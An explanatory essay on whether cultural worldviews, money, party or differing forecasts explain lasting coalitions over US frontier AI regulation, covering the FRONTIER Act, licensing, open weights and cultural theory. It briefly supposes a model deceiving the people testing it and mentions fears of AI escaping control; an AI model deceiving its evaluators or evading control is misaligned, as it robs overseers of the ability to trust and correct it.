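# Do worldviews explain why coalitions over AI regulation stay divided?

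## The dispute over frontier AI rules and the camps in it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Only a handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and since about 2023 legislators, firms, researchers and campaign groups have argued over what rules should bind those companies. They tend to fall into camps, which have persisted through successive bills. Some political scientists explain lasting divisions of this kind by worldviews, which are general attitudes to how society should be ordered that people hold before, and independently of, any opinion on the technology. On this account, someone who resents rank or trusts markets already leans toward a position on AI rules before considering the arguments. Simpler competing explanations are money, party loyalty and honest disagreement about what AI will do.

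### What the rules would do

Recent American bills identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Training computation is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and the bill would let a Commerce Department official raise the threshold later.

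The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes duties that grow with the developer's size. Under the bill, every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks, and tell the government about critical safety incidents such as theft of a model or loss of control over it. A developer with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and submit to a yearly independent audit. The very largest developers (above $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending) would have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time.

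Disclosure and audit requirements are among the milder proposals. Under a licensing scheme, a developer would need permission before building or releasing a model. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) lists licences, compulsory audits before release and an international regime as the programme of those who fear catastrophe. Under a narrower power in the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model for 90 days at a time after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Liability rules apply through the courts after harm has occurred. One proposal, from the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would let victims of hacking by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) sue the agents' developers and operators, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*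 (2026).

Other proposals concern the pace of AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want a permanent ban on "superintelligence", which a summary from Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines partly as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Their bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator has rules and a process for reviewing models.

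A separate dispute is over whether to limit the publication of model weights, the numbers set during training that determine how a model behaves. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run and alter the model, and the developer cannot take it back. Supporters of limits consider this dangerous, while opponents think it checks the power of the few firms that would otherwise own the technology. Rinehart (2024), in *The Four Fault Lines in AI Policy*, found both opinions among the AI safety advocates he met in Washington.

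The camps also disagree about who should set the rules. WKAR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026) reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, wants companies to police safety themselves and argues that a moratorium would hand the lead to China. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) described a December 2026 panel at which the Utah Republican Doug Fiefia defended the states as "laboratories of democracy", while Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, asked for one standard across all fifty states. They were debating pre-emption, a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own laws on a subject. Pre-emption can act as a ceiling, which voids stricter state laws, or as a floor, which lets them stand. Sanders wants binding international rules.

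People who agree on what AI rules should require can still disagree about who should set them. Fiefia wants AI companies to publish safety protocols and report incidents, much as the FRONTIER Act would require, but the version of the Act introduced in July would have barred Utah from imposing such requirements itself.

### The camps as observers draw them

Observers who know this dispute well have sketched its camps, but nobody has taken a census of the people in it. Jonathan Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, divides the field into accelerationists, "safetyists" and skeptics. In November 2025 he put one speaker from each group on stage for the Berkman Klein Center's *AI Triad*. Michel Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, written for journalists new to the subject, has a longer list. By his definition, members of a tribe must share more than an opinion. They must also see AI as something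 larger than a product or a day job, feel some camaraderie, and have events, funders or online forums in common.

The people who fear catastrophe think that developers may soon build systems nobody can control, which could lead to human extinction. Justen traces them from a 1990s mailing list, through the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the web forum LessWrong, to the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has directed more than $530 million to the cause since 2016. After the release of ChatGPT, eminent scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined the camp, and its concerns widened to include job loss and the concentration of power. Its members disagree with one another a good deal. Some see Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI, reportedly over safety, as the cautious developer that might prevent a catastrophe, while others see it as hypocritical.

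Accelerationists see delay as the danger, because it means losing lives that better medicine or faster growth would have saved. They also suspect that governments will use AI rules to extend their power, and that established firms will use talk of safety to shut out smaller ones. The movement's most enthusiastic version, "effective accelerationism" or e/acc, emerged on Twitter in late 2022. Justen thinks its spirit has since passed to what he calls the Tech Right, whose best-known figures are the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI.

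A third camp focuses on harm that AI already causes, including biased facial recognition, badly paid data work, water and energy use, and the market power of a few companies. Timnit Gebru, whom Google dismissed from its AI ethics team in 2020, is a leading figure. According to Tran, the camp's remedies mostly extend existing law and include consumer protection, audits of hiring software for bias, and antitrust. Both this camp and the safety camp want more regulation, but Justen observes that the typical safety advocate likes technology and enjoys riding in driverless taxis, while critics of present harms tend to despise AI products. Support for stricter rules therefore does not by itself indicate a particular worldview.

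Defenders of open models and advocates of national security are harder to place. Some accelerationists who dislike large incumbents support open weights, but in 2024 Rinehart also found support from both J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. Both valued the competition that open weights would bring. *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (Schneier on Security, 2023) gives national security its own camp, the "warriors". Justen considered "China hawks" for his list but left them out, because nearly everyone in Washington wants to beat China and people invoke that aim for opposite policies. Safety advocates cite it to argue for strict controls on chip exports, while the Tech Right cites it to argue for selling chips freely so that the world depends on American technology.

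Set side by side, four of the sketches agree on very little beyond the first row.

| Concern | Schneier on Security (2023) | Berkman Klein Center (2025) | Justen (to December 2025) | Frazier (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Doomsayers | Safetyists | AI safety | Doomers |
| Faster development | No separate camp | Accelerationists | e/acc, later the Tech Right | Accelerationists |
| Present harms, corporate power | Reformers | Skeptics | Ethics & Bias, later "Bluesky AI" | None |
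| Open models | No separate camp | None | A concern within e/acc | None |
| National security | Warriors | None | Considered and left out | None |
| Populist right | None | None | MAGA base | None |

The last column comes from Frazier (2026), whose *The End of the AI Binary* set out the two-way division to argue that it had collapsed. A more unusual division, in From the New World's *The AI Trident*, sorts people by how much AI matters to their religious outlook, which puts the most committed accelerationists and the most committed doomers in the same group. The sketches also classify some individuals differently. Tran counts Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton researchers who hold that AI is a "normal" technology like electricity, as leading skeptics, while Justen places them in no tribe because nobody holds conferences or lobbies for their thesis.

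These lists are useful for showing who talks to whom, but they are not research findings. None of the observers sampled the participants, measured their beliefs, or tested whether those beliefs cluster as the labels imply. Some also have a stake in the matter. Justen, for example, discloses that his employer takes money from Coefficient Giving. The lists also tend to assume what causes the divisions. The Berkman Klein Center's panel announcement called AI "a battleground of competing values, incentives, and worldviews", which groups together factors that a test of the worldview explanation has to distinguish.

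### Unlikely allies and divided Republicans

In mid-2025 Sacks and his allies tried to get Congress to pass a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Steve Bannon, the nationalist strategist who once worked in Trump's White House, campaigned against it, as did Hawley and, on the left, Sanders and Elizabeth Warren. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. In September 2026 Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other at a Washington rally for curbs on AI, and both said the technology was dangerous and the government too slow.

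Sanders and Bannon disagreed about what to do about AI. Sanders wanted legislation and binding international rules. Bannon said that the remedy "has to be executive action", accused the companies that ask for safety rules of building "a moat, a cartel", and called for the removal of Chinese nationals from American laboratories, according to WKAR and Scripps News' *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*. People can oppose the same measure for unrelated reasons, as when a defender of states' rights and someone who fears human extinction vote against the same clause. The disagreement over remedies suggests that something similar happened here, although both men plainly distrust private power, which could support an explanation based on worldviews. Two politicians are thin evidence for any general claim.

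The opposite case comes from Utah, where Fiefia wrote a bill in 2026 that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A state House committee passed it without dissent. In February the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", and the bill died in that chamber. Both sides were Republican. Fiefia had also sold technology for Google and Workday, so one might have expected him to sympathize with the industry. In June he unseated a sitting Republican senator with 69.5 percent of the primary vote (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Many things affect a primary, but his position on AI evidently did not stop Republican voters from nominating him.

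### Four explanations, and what each has to explain

According to the worldview explanation, people judge AI by attitudes that have nothing to do with it. They see danger where a technology strengthens the kind of power they already dislike, and they favour rules that suit the kind of society they already want.

An explanation from material interest is based on who stands to gain or lose money, jobs or influence. Schneier on Security gave one in 2023, arguing that the rules Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta were then asking for would be expensive to follow and therefore protect the leading companies from start-ups.

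Party is the third possible explanation. Politicians and voters may take their position from their own party's leaders. The Utah case fits this explanation poorly, and so does the FRONTIER Act, which had three sponsors from each party when it was introduced.

The last explanation is that people expect different things from AI. Someone who thinks machines will surpass human intelligence within five years, and may then escape control, has reason to want a pause whatever their politics. Rinehart reported that in about a dozen meetings with AI safety advocates, existential risk was nearly everyone's main motive, and most had a specific date in mind for human-level AI.

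Around 1998, Yudkowsky wanted to reach superhuman intelligence as fast as possible and called that goal "the Interim Meaning of Life"; he now wants to stop development. He changed his mind after he began working on how to make such a system benevolent and found no answer that satisfied him. This looks more like a changed prediction than a changed view of society. Frazier describes a similar shift in government. The Trump administration had been firmly accelerationist, but in May 2026, after tests showed that new models could help unskilled attackers carry out extensive cyberattacks, officials were reportedly considering a review of models before release. If worldviews are stable, they cannot easily explain a change within weeks.

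Neither case rules out worldviews, because the explanations overlap. People's general attitudes may shape which predictions they find believable, so a difference in expectations may partly reflect a difference in worldview. Financial interest can have the same effect on someone whose salary depends on a forecast. Telling these explanations apart requires measuring attitudes and expectations separately, preferably in the same people.

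An individual's opinion depends on that person's beliefs, loyalties and circumstances, but an organisation has to answer to members, funders and customers, and its position need not match the private opinions of its staff. Schruers speaks for the companies in his association, and his own attitude to authority or equality may have no bearing on what he asks Congress for. Anthropic's motives are less clear. It endorsed SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblower protection at frontier developers, while major companies in the industry opposed it. The endorsement could reflect its founders' convictions or, as Bannon sees it, an attempt to protect itself from competitors.

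Allies can join a coalition for different reasons and stay for others, so why it lasts is a separate question. The opponents of the moratorium held together in November 2025, when its supporters tried to attach similar language to a defence bill. Tran borrows from the historian Thomas Sugrue the idea of an alliance that rests on shared stakes in a crisis and needs no shared ideology, and hopes that safetyists and skeptics will form one. The partnership behind the FRONTIER Act has proved more fragile. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan, the bill's Democratic author, was reworking it that month so that stricter state laws would survive, and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes. Neither of their worldviews had likely changed since July, but Democrats had won both houses of Congress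 in November, and a Democrat no longer needed a Republican partner on the same terms.

A survey can show whether individuals with certain attitudes favour stricter rules, but not why a trade association lobbies as it does. Records of votes and lobbying can show who took the same side and for how long, but they don't establish what any of them believed.

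## Cultural theory and what it predicts about AI rules

The worldview explanation owes most to cultural theory. Mary Douglas, a British anthropologist, and Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, applied it to modern technology in *Risk and Culture* (1982). They observed that nobody can know every danger, yet everyone has to act as if they did, so people must choose which dangers to worry about. They argued that people choose the ones that threaten the way of life they prefer, so a dispute over risk is partly a dispute over how to live together.

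### Danger and blame

Douglas studied taboo before she turned to modern risk. The Hima people of Uganda believed that cattle would sicken and die if women had contact with them. Cattle did die, but this explanation also kept women's roles separate from men's. Tansey and O'Riordan (1999), in *Cultural theory and risk*, compare this case with fourteenth-century Europe, where bad water was a constant hazard but became a political issue only when persecutors accused Jews of poisoning the wells. In both cases the danger was real, and the explanation for it served an existing social order.

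Technical analysts often score a risk by multiplying the probability of exposure by the size of the harm (R = P × M), and then propose reducing the largest risks first. Cultural theorists accept this calculation but ask why some hazards become public scandals while people tolerate others. They look for the explanation in who would take the blame and who would gain power.

*Risk and Culture* used this idea to explain American environmentalism. Americans were living longer, yet by the 1970s many felt more at risk. Douglas and Wildavsky thought the reason was social. The Vietnam War and Watergate had weakened trust in government, and small voluntary groups gained influence as government lost it. A group without ranks struggles to keep its members, and a huge outside danger helps hold them together. They argued that environmental groups stressed nuclear power because even a small chance of catastrophe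 could keep people committed to the cause.

The argument drew hostility because it explained one side's fears by the needs of that side's organisations. John Adams, who has written on risk in the same tradition, reports in a draft retrospective, also titled *Risk and Culture* (2024), that deep green environmentalists see the theory as part of a conspiracy by the chemical and nuclear industries. Verweij, Ney and Thompson acknowledge in *Cultural Theory's contributions to climate science* (2022) that other cultural theorists have often called the book an inaccurate application of the theory, and that Douglas later tried to make amends. The version most researchers now use owes more to *Cultural Theory* (1990), in which Thompson, Ellis and Wildavsky argued that social life involves more than hierarchy and individualism, and added egalitarianism and fatalism.

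### Grid and group

The four worldviews come from two dimensions, group and grid. Group, in the 1990 definition, is the extent to which a person belongs to units with clear boundaries. The more someone belongs, the more the unit decides for them. Grid is the extent to which rules imposed from outside prescribe what a person may do.

Thompson and Verweij (2004), in *The Case for Clumsiness*, give a monastery as an extreme case of high group, because its members give up private property on entering and depend on the community for everything. People in a low-group setting choose associates to suit their own interests, but can't count on anyone for help if things go badly. Grid is high where sex, birth, seniority or office fixes a person's role, and low where people can compete or negotiate for roles.

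| Worldview | Grid | Group | Picture of nature | Trusts | Blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | High | High | Robust within limits | Certified experts, lasting institutions | People who ignore expert rules |
| Individualism | Low | Low | Robust | Markets, and other people until they cheat | Meddling officials, alarmists |
| Egalitarianism | Low | High | Fragile | Equals | Profit-seeking firms, unequal institutions |
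| Fatalism | High | Low | Capricious | Nobody | Nobody in particular |

The pictures of nature come from the ecologist C. S. Holling, who noticed that specialists in forests, fisheries and grasslands had four different ideas about how an ecosystem responds to disturbance. Cultural theorists draw each idea as a ball on a surface and match it to the social arrangement it would justify.

People in a hierarchy belong to one group but hold different ranks, and those at the top need a reason to command. Their ball sits in a hollow between two humps. It rolls back after a small push but not after a large one, and it takes an expert to say where the limit lies. Individualists deal with one another as free agents under few rules. Their ball lies in a deep bowl and always returns to the bottom, so people can experiment without asking permission. Egalitarians commit to a group but accept no ranks inside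 it. Their ball balances on an upturned bowl, where any push may send it off for good, so everyone has to show restraint. Fatalists live under rules made by others, with no group to support them. Their ball rolls about on a flat surface, so they learn nothing from pushing it, and effort seems pointless.

Each picture goes with a belief about people. Hierarchists think good institutions can redeem flawed people. Individualists think everyone is self-seeking but that this does no great harm. Egalitarians think people care for one another until markets and hierarchies corrupt them. Fatalists expect people to be fickle.

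Thompson, in *Cultural Theory, Climate Change and Clumsiness*, finds all four types in the dispute over the Brent Spar, an oil storage structure that Shell proposed to sink in the Atlantic. Shell was the market actor and the British government, which approved the plan, was the hierarchical one. Greenpeace, the egalitarian, landed a helicopter on the structure while it was being towed. Motorists, particularly in Germany, stopped buying Shell's petrol, and the company dropped the plan. Thompson's fatalists are the people who never heard of the dispute, or who agreed with whoever had last argued the case on television. The example shows what the egalitarian and fatalist types add, since an analyst who looked only at the company and the regulator would have expected the structure to be sunk. But Thompson assigned the labels after he knew how everyone had behaved.

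### From a way of life to a policy preference

In *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, Yale law professor Dan Kahan divides the causal claim in two. He says that some beliefs about danger suit a given way of life better than others, and that people gravitate toward the beliefs that suit theirs.

Industrial pollution illustrates how values can lead to positions on regulation. Someone who values solidarity and dislikes rank sees commerce and industry as a source of unjust inequality. Societies restrict activities they come to regard as harmful and censure those who engage in them, so evidence that factories poison rivers would lead to restrictions on something this person already objects to. This person therefore accepts such evidence more readily than reassuring evidence, and supports strict regulation. An individualist, who likes commerce and can see that the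 same evidence would lead to restrictions on it, is inclined to dismiss the danger and oppose the rule.

The step that needs the most defence is the claim that people notice what it suits their way of life to notice. Douglas and Wildavsky argued that people hold such beliefs because the beliefs support their way of life. Social scientists call this reasoning functionalist, and many distrust it because a belief's benefit to a group does not by itself cause members to hold it.

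### Cultural cognition

Kahan's version of cultural theory, which he calls cultural cognition, gives a psychological answer. Its central mechanism is identity-protective cognition, the tendency of people to fit their beliefs to those of the groups that matter to them. These groups provide friendship, status, self-esteem and material help, which members put at risk if they come to disagree with the others about a charged issue. People therefore unknowingly resist evidence that would set them apart. This avoids the functionalist difficulty, because each person is protecting something of their own.

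Cultural theory also gives a reason why someone with no stake in the AI industry might hold a firm opinion on it. A single voter's view of a licensing law will hardly affect whether the law passes, but it may affect how friends and colleagues regard that voter. More information does not necessarily lead such people to agree, and in an experiment on nanotechnology, balanced information made people with opposing worldviews disagree more.

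Kahan measures worldviews with two scales built from statements that people agree or disagree with. The first represents grid and runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism. A typical item is "We have gone too far in pushing equal rights in this country." The second represents group and runs from individualism to communitarianism, with items such as "The government interferes far too much in our everyday lives." Each respondent's two scores place them at one point on a map. Earlier researchers used a separate scale for each worldview, so the same person could score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian.

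Kahan regards the "white male effect" as some of the best evidence for his mechanism. White men in the United States tend to rate risks of all kinds lower than women and minorities do. In a national sample of 1,800 people, Kahan and his collaborators found that the racial difference over environmental risk disappeared once they accounted for hierarchy and individualism. The difference between men and women disappeared once they accounted for the extreme skepticism of white men with hierarchical views. Kahan thinks these men gain their standing from positions of authority in industry and government, and that environmental warnings cast blame on the people who hold such positions. The survey establishes who doubts the warnings but supports this account of their motive only indirectly.

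In the older theory, high grid with low group should produce fatalists. Kahan says he never understood why, and he puts the American cowboy in that quadrant of his map instead. The cowboy resents outside interference with his ranch but expects his wife, children and ranch hands to keep to their places. He is far from passive, and he dismisses some dangers, such as global warming, while taking others very seriously.

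### A licence and an audit before release

Suppose Congress barred developers from releasing a frontier model, including by publishing its weights, without a federal licence that depended on an outside audit. Wildavsky died in 1993 and Douglas in 2007, long before anyone proposed such a law, so the positions here are derived from the theory's premises. In environmental disputes, the four pictures describe how nature responds to disturbance. The derivations assume that the nearest equivalent for a frontier model is whether society could recover from a bad release.

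Individualists think developers find faults fastest by putting a product into use, and that rivals or customers punish the careless ones. To them, the danger is licensing, which makes every newcomer ask permission and protects the firms that already have it. They oppose the licensing law and blame officials who gain power from public alarm. Individualists object less to audits if developers can choose whether to buy one and from whom. They also accept lawsuits after the event, because markets need someone to enforce contracts.

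The hierarchist believes that models are safe up to some level of capability and that qualified people can identify that level. The FRONTIER Act's training threshold is one such limit. The hierarchist supports both the licence and the audit, wants auditors to hold official credentials, and blames developers who release models without authorisation. A permanent ban appeals less to the hierarchist, who expects proper management to make the technology usable.

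Egalitarians expect that a single bad release could do irreversible harm everywhere, mostly to people who had no say in it. They therefore think the developer should have to prove the model safe and the public should see the proof. They support the audit if the auditor is independent of the industry. They also support the licence, but with more suspicion, because a regulator and a large company would settle it between them. They blame the pursuit of profit and the concentration of power in a few firms.

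A fatalist sees no point in regulating AI, believing that rules won't change what the models do and that companies will find a way around the law. Thompson remarks that fatalists seldom speak in policy debates, and that those who did would not be fatalists, so the hearings on this bill would not include them.

The theory thus predicts that hierarchists and egalitarians will ally in support of the law and individualists will oppose it. The actual camps partly match this. Accelerationists sound much like individualists, and critics of present harms sound like egalitarians. People who fear extinction are harder to place. They share the egalitarian's sense that one mistake may be final, but *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) associates them with technical research and global containment, remedies that a hierarchist would favor. Cultural theorists allow for alliances between worldviews, so a mixed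 camp does not refute the theory, but it does mean that belonging to this camp is a poor guide to a person's worldview.

### Where the theory allows two answers

The prediction for hierarchists took one side of a disagreement within cultural theory. Thompson and Verweij describe hierarchists who take climate change seriously and want experts and international bodies to manage it. Kahan, following the older account, describes hierarchists who dismiss environmental dangers because the warnings cast doubt on the competence of those in charge. Which description fits depends on which authorities a person looks up to.

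Hierarchists could disagree about frontier AI because they can defer to different authorities. One who respects regulators and scientific bodies would back the licence. Another might see the established developors as pillars of national strength, and the licence as an obstacle to competent people competing with China. The political psychologist Karl Dake, who built the theory's first survey scales while he was Wildavsky's student, counted support for military preparedness and for centralised production among the marks of hierarchy. Both are compatible with having a few very large AI companies that work closely with the government.

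The story about climate change that Thompson and Verweij attribute to egalitarians includes two remedies. The first is the precautionary principle, under which nobody may go ahead with an activity until they have shown it to be harmless. The second is to return decisions from large central bodies to the grassroots. These remedies rarely conflict over factory emissions, but they do over open weights. Precaution is a reason not to publish a model's weights, while the wish to disperse power is a reason to publish them and to oppose a licensing law that would restrict publication.

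Fatalists can give different answers to the same opinion poll question. In a 2009 post on how the worldviews can cooperate, Matthew Taylor of the RSA, a British charity, described an engaged and an antagonistic form of each worldview. His engaged fatalist is respectful and compliant, while the antagonistic one is cynical and resistant. If a poll asked about the licensing law, the first might go along with whatever the government decided and the second might reject every option.

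The theory makes a firm prediction about the licence only for individualists, so it predicts less than its four types suggest. If hierarchists favour the law, that fits Thompson's account, and if they oppose it, that fits Kahan's. To test the theory, a researcher has to choose between the accounts before looking at the data. People in the high-grid, low-group quadrant would be good to study, because the older theory implies that they are apathetic about AI licensing and Kahan's implies that they fiercely oppose it.

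### Is the explanation circular?

It is circular to call a campaign group egalitarian because it attacks AI companies and then explain the attacks by its egalitarianism. The Brent Spar account risks this mistake, and so would any attempt to infer a group's worldview from its submission to Congress.

Measuring a worldview separately from the opinions it is meant to explain would avoid circular reasoning. Thompson and Verweij come close to this when they note that Earth First!, an environmental group, had no formal leaders or highly paid professional staff. Those facts are evidence about grid and group that doesn't depend on what members thought about rainforests. In 1985 Jonathan Gross and Steve Rayner proposed counting such things as how often a group meets and how much of their time members spend in it. According to Tansey and O'Riordan, Gross and Rayner conceded that this would be extremely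 difficult in practice. Without such measurements, it is uncertain which worldview label fits a group. Thompson calls Greenpeace strongly egalitarian, while Thompson and Verweij say its organisation and policies have both grown more hierarchical. It remains unclear whether either change caused the other.

Survey questions that measure worldviews can overlap with the opinions those worldviews are meant to explain. One of Kahan's individualism items is "Government regulations are almost always a waste of everyone's time and money." Someone who agrees with it and opposes AI licensing has more or less given the same answer twice. One of Dake's egalitarian items was a statement that big institutions and technological growth were hindering human brotherhood, which is close to an opinion about AI companies.

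Kahan replies that the items are only signs of an underlying disposition, and that the test is whether the disposition accounts for beliefs about a wide range of risks. This reply works better for his hierarchy scale than for his individualism scale. The hierarchy items cover women's rights, racial discrimination and the traditional family, which have no logical connection to climate change, yet they help to predict what people believe about it. If they also predicted opinions on a licence for frontier models, the charge of circularity would be hard to sustain. A result that rested on the individualism scale alone would deserve more suspicion.

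Some critics also doubt that anything could count against the theory. Verweij and colleagues answer that it is falsifiable, since it limits the basic ways of organising and perceiving social life to four, and they cite experiments, surveys and case studies that in their view confirm it. They also point to its "theory of surprise", which holds that people leave a way of life when events repeatedly contradict what it led them to expect. Richard Ellis, whom they quote, calls culture a prism and "not a prison". This answers the complaint that the theory lets groups dictate what their members think, but it also makes the theory harder to test. The theory can now accommodate both an accelerationist who ignores a run of alarming test results and one who changes sides because of them. Unless someone specifies beforehand how many surprises it takes to make a person switch, neither case is much evidence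 for or against the theory. Thompson and Verweij had written in 2004 that the competing stories about climate change were "curiously immune" to scientific facts.

### Persons or settings, and why four

Cultural theorists disagree about whether individuals or institutions have worldviews. Douglas favoured the stability hypothesis, that individuals have worldviews and seek out surroundings that match them. Someone from a hierarchical family, for example, takes a job in a hierarchical organisation. Rayner defended the mobility hypothesis, that institutions have worldviews and people adopt them only while they have a role there. He had studied a hospital in which surgeons worked in a competitive, individualist culture and the radiation protection officer in a hierarchical one.

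The choice matters for AI policy because people often move between laboratories, campaign groups and government. If Rayner is right, a researcher who leaves a non-profit for a frontier developer should soon argue differently about licences, and a survey of that person's general attitudes would explain little. His hypothesis fits lobbyists, who have to speak for an employer. It fits less well with Doug Fiefia, the former technology salesman behind the Utah bill, though Rayner could answer that a legislature is a different setting from a sales office.

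Tansey and O'Riordan attribute beliefs about risk to people's social settings. They object that surveys of individuals merely replace the single rational actor of economics with four fixed personalities. Kahan replies that political conflict over risk makes no sense if the opponents are just whoever happens to be at work or at the university that day. He proposes moving people at random between institutions to see whether their beliefs about risk change. Comparing the people already in each institution would not settle the question, because they may have chosen it to suit their views. Kahan knew of nobody who had run such an experiment, and he doubted that it would support Rayner.

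Critics have also questioned why there should be exactly four types. Grid and group look like matters of degree, which could leave room for types in between. *Risk and Culture* used three types of culture, while Thompson, Ellis and Wildavsky counted five, including a much-disputed "hermit". Thompson and Verweij accept that the objection is reasonable, but answer it with a mathematical treatment by Manfred Schmutzer and Wyllis Bandler, who described social relations by how open they are and how strongly they connect people, and found only four stable solutions. This might show that intermediate ways of life can't last, but not that every person fits one of the four.

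Kahan makes that distinction himself and treats both dimensions as continuous. He adds that, to his knowledge, nobody had tested the claim that only a few ways of life are viable. Defenders of the theory also argue that real organisations combine the four types in changing proportions. That is plausible for a company like Anthropic, which competes in a market, answers to a formal structure and professes a mission. But if any mixture is possible, finding an organisation that fits none of the types would not count as evidence against the theory.

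### Clumsy solutions

Cultural theorists argue that more debate will not bring agreement between people who start from different premises, and that if a policy satisfies only one worldview, people who hold the others will work to undo it. In *Clumsy Solutions for a Complex World*, Verweij, Douglas and colleagues (2006) therefore recommend policies that combine all the opposing views of the problem and its solution. The word "clumsy" comes from the law professor Michael Shapiro, who wanted to escape the idea that one definition of a problem must win.

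The case for clumsiness rests partly on the claim that each way of life fails on its own. Thompson and Verweij argue that hierarchies left alone become corrupt and stop innovating, that markets need an outside authority to enforce contracts, and that groups of equals can settle disagreements peacefully only by continuing to talk. They also doubt that there is one correct way to arrive at a clumsy policy, and would combine elements of three approaches. An egalitarian would have everyone affected deliberate as equals until they agree. A hierarchist would ask experts to listen to the public and then design the compromise. An individualist would set up checks and balances that force opponents to answer each other's criticisms, without requiring them to agree.

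A clumsy version of the licensing law might require only the largest developers to hold a licence, with experts setting and revising the threshold. It could exempt small firms and let approved auditors compete for business, which would meet part of the individualist's objection. Published audit reports and a formal role for workers and other affected people would give egalitarians some of what they want. The fatalist is harder to include, but the law could allow for doubt about whether any of this will work by expiring unless somebody can show that the audits caught real faults. The FRONTIER Act, with its tiered duties and outside verifier, already mixes approaches in this way. That doesn't confirm the theory, because legislators who need votes from several sides would produce a mixture even if the theory were wrong.

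The main evidence that the approach works is its record on climate policy, most of which was compiled by its supporters. *Clumsy solutions and climate change* (Verweij, 2022) lists seven predictions derived from the idea, including the fate of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol and the effectiveness of a non-binding global treaty, and concludes that they have held up. The 2015 Paris Agreement resembles what Verweij and his colleagues had called for, although they claim no credit for it. The record on Kyoto is mixed. In June 2004 Thompson and Verweij wrote that the Protocol had collapsed because Russia would not ratify it, but Russia ratified it that November and it came into force in February 2005. They may still have been right that it would do little to limit emissions.

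Climate policy can combine several approaches, because a carbon price, a research programme and a treaty can operate side by side. Publishing a model's weights is a single, irreversible act, so a compromise that allows it under certain conditions still brings about nearly everything its opponents fear. The permanent ban on superintelligence that Sanders and Casar propose is also hard to compromise on, because it fails in its purpose if even one developer is allowed to go ahead. Thompson and Verweij hold that none of the competing climate stories is wholly right or wrong. But if a system beyond human control is possible within a few years, some parties to the AI dispute are mistaken about the danger, and giving each of them a part in the law would not show which ones.

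## How shared beliefs could hold a coalition together

Cultural theory offers a reason why a person might distrust large companies, but people who share that distrust may never meet or may want different laws. A coalition needs people to find one another, agree on a demand and keep working together after a bill fails. Political scientists explain how this happens with a separate theory, the Advocacy Coalition Framework. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith published it in 1988 and first applied it mainly to American energy and environmental policy.

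### Three layers of belief

The framework starts from the observation that policy has become too complicated for generalists. Sabatier and Christopher Weible (2007), in *Theories of the Policy Process*, call the people who specialise in one subject in one territory, such as California water policy, a "policy subsystem". It includes legislators, officials and lobbyists, but also researchers, journalists and sometimes judges. Specialists form an advocacy coalition when they hold similar basic beliefs about the subject and also coordinate. Coordination can be strong, such as carrying out a joint plan, or weak, such as watching what allies do and responding. A subsystem generally has two to five coalitions, and researchers follow them for a decade or more. Justen's AI tribes, which share events, funders or forums, come close to being advocacy coalitions, but he did not test whether their members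 coordinate on policy.

Beliefs come in three layers. The deep core consists of general assumptions about human nature, the relative importance of liberty and equality, and the proper roles of governments and markets. People acquire these largely in childhood and apply them to almost every subject, so the worldviews of cultural theory would belong in this layer. Policy core beliefs apply across a single subject. For frontier AI, they would include how serious the danger is, what causes it, whose welfare counts, and whether companies or governments should decide what gets released. Secondary beliefs concern details, such as where to set the training threshold or how long a suspension should last.

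The policy core thus contains both predictions and values. A coalition whose members share only a forecast about AI would fit the framework just as well as one whose members share a view of society. Evidence that shared beliefs hold AI coalitions together would therefore not, by itself, favour the worldview explanation.

A person's deep core beliefs do not determine their policy core beliefs. Sabatier and Weible mention conservatives who generally prefer markets but support much more government intervention on water pollution, because they recognise that the market fails there. Someone who believes in markets could support AI licences for the same reason.

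The deeper layers resist change partly because they consist largely of values, which new information can't easily refute. Broader beliefs are also harder to change. For example, it is easier to change people's minds about the causes of air pollution in Los Angeles than about its causes in the whole United States. People also filter new information through what they already believe, so opposing coalitions can read the same study very differently. If a developer reported that its model had deceived the people testing it, one reader might see proof of danger and another proof that testing works.

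### The devil shift

The same filters distort how people see their opponents. People feel losses more strongly than gains, so they remember their defeats better than their victories, and they tend to ignore evidence that the other side means well. As a result, they see their opponents as more powerful, less trustworthy and more evil than they probably are. Sabatier and his collaborators call this the devil shift.

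Fear of a ruthless opponent may help explain why people join in a coalition's work at all. Someone who wants an AI law will benefit from it whether or not they helped pass it, so they have a reason to leave the work to others. Fear makes the work seem more worthwhile. Sabatier and Weible add that allies who trust each other can cooperate easily, and that weak coordination takes little effort. They acknowledged in 2007 that nobody had tested these explanations.

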